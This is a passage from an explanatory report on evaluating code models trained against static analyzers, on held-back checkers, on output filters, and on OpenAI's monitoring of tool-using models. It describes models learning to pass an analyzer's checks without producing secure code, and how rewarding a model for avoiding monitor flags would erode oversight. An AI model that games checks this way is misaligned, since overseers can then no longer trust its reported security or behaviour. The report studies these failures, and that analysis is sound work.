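Lunghi and colleagues measured a similar gap without any training. They tested four ways of giving analyzer warnings to three models, on tasks chosen because analyzers tend to flag their solutions. In all 12 combinations, significantly more programs worked and passed the analyzers. When a separate language model judged security instead, only 2 of the 12 improved significantly. With DeepSeek-V4.1-flash and warnings added to the instructions, the share of working programs that passed the analyzers rose by 47 percentage points, but the share that worked and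 that the judge considered secure rose by 12 points.

The figures for REAL may be exaggerated in the same way, because Yao and colleagues used one analyzer both to train the models and to score their security. SQL injection fell from 12% to zero by the analyzer's count, but an independent test might still find cases. The same problem affects their comparison with a model trained on security tests instead of the analyzer. On the set with various security faults, the analyzer passed 83% of REAL's programs and 47% of the other model's, but only REAL had been trained with the analyzer. REAL also produced more working programs, 76% compared with 63%, and that result comes from ordinary functional tests that don't depend on the analyzer.

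### Holding back a separate check

Developers can avoid some of this by using a second checker only to evaluate the model. *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation* (2026), for example, treats CodeQL's verdict as an approximation. It adds a benchmark that also uses another analyzer, SonarQube, and a manual inspection of 40 programs.

The second checker has to use different rules from the first. Lunghi and colleagues found that Semgrep's and Bandit's results tended to rise and fall together, because the two tools share rules for the most common faults in the test programs. If a model has learned to write code that passes one, its code will probably pass the other, whether or not it is secure.

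Comparing several analyzers may still leave it uncertain whether a program is secure. Dai and colleagues ran three analyzers on the same model's programs, and the tools rated 99%, 75% and 65% of the programs secure. The researchers also checked a sample by hand and found 21 vulnerable programs and 21 safe ones. The best of the three analyzers detected nine of the vulnerable programs, and CodeQL detected two. A language model detected 20 but also flagged 18 of the safe programs. Human judgment is not a perfect standard either. Lunghi and colleagues asked two experienced engineers to judge 50 programs, and the engineers agreed on only 33.

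A held-back checker can also gradually lose its independence. If developers train ten versions of a model and release the one that scores best on that checker, they also select for the checker's blind spots, though less strongly than if they had trained on it. They would need to use the checker sparingly or replace it from time to time.

For rare and severe harms, developers can keep an output filter in place after training. Safe completions reduced unsafe answers, but in the comparison of released models, human reviewers still rated about 10% of GPT-5 Thinking's answers to prompts about illegal activity unsafe. The reward also does little to prevent the worst answers, because one that could help cause a catastrophe can score zero, the same as one that clearly breaks a lesser rule. If the model gives the catastrophic kind once in 100,000 requests, eliminating it raises the average reward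 by at most 0.00001. Developers can add more requests of this kind to the training set, but only those they anticipate.

OpenAI combines the two approaches. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes a "defense in depth" that includes model alignment, blocking safeguards and monitoring. With GPT-6 Astra, the company began monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, to detect misaligned behaviour. OpenAI says this takes significant computing power.

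The company also uses the monitor's findings to improve its models, which could weaken the monitor as an independent check. This does little harm to the check if engineers read the flags and correct the underlying problem. But if they rewarded the model directly for avoiding flags, they would no longer know whether fewer flags meant better behaviour.
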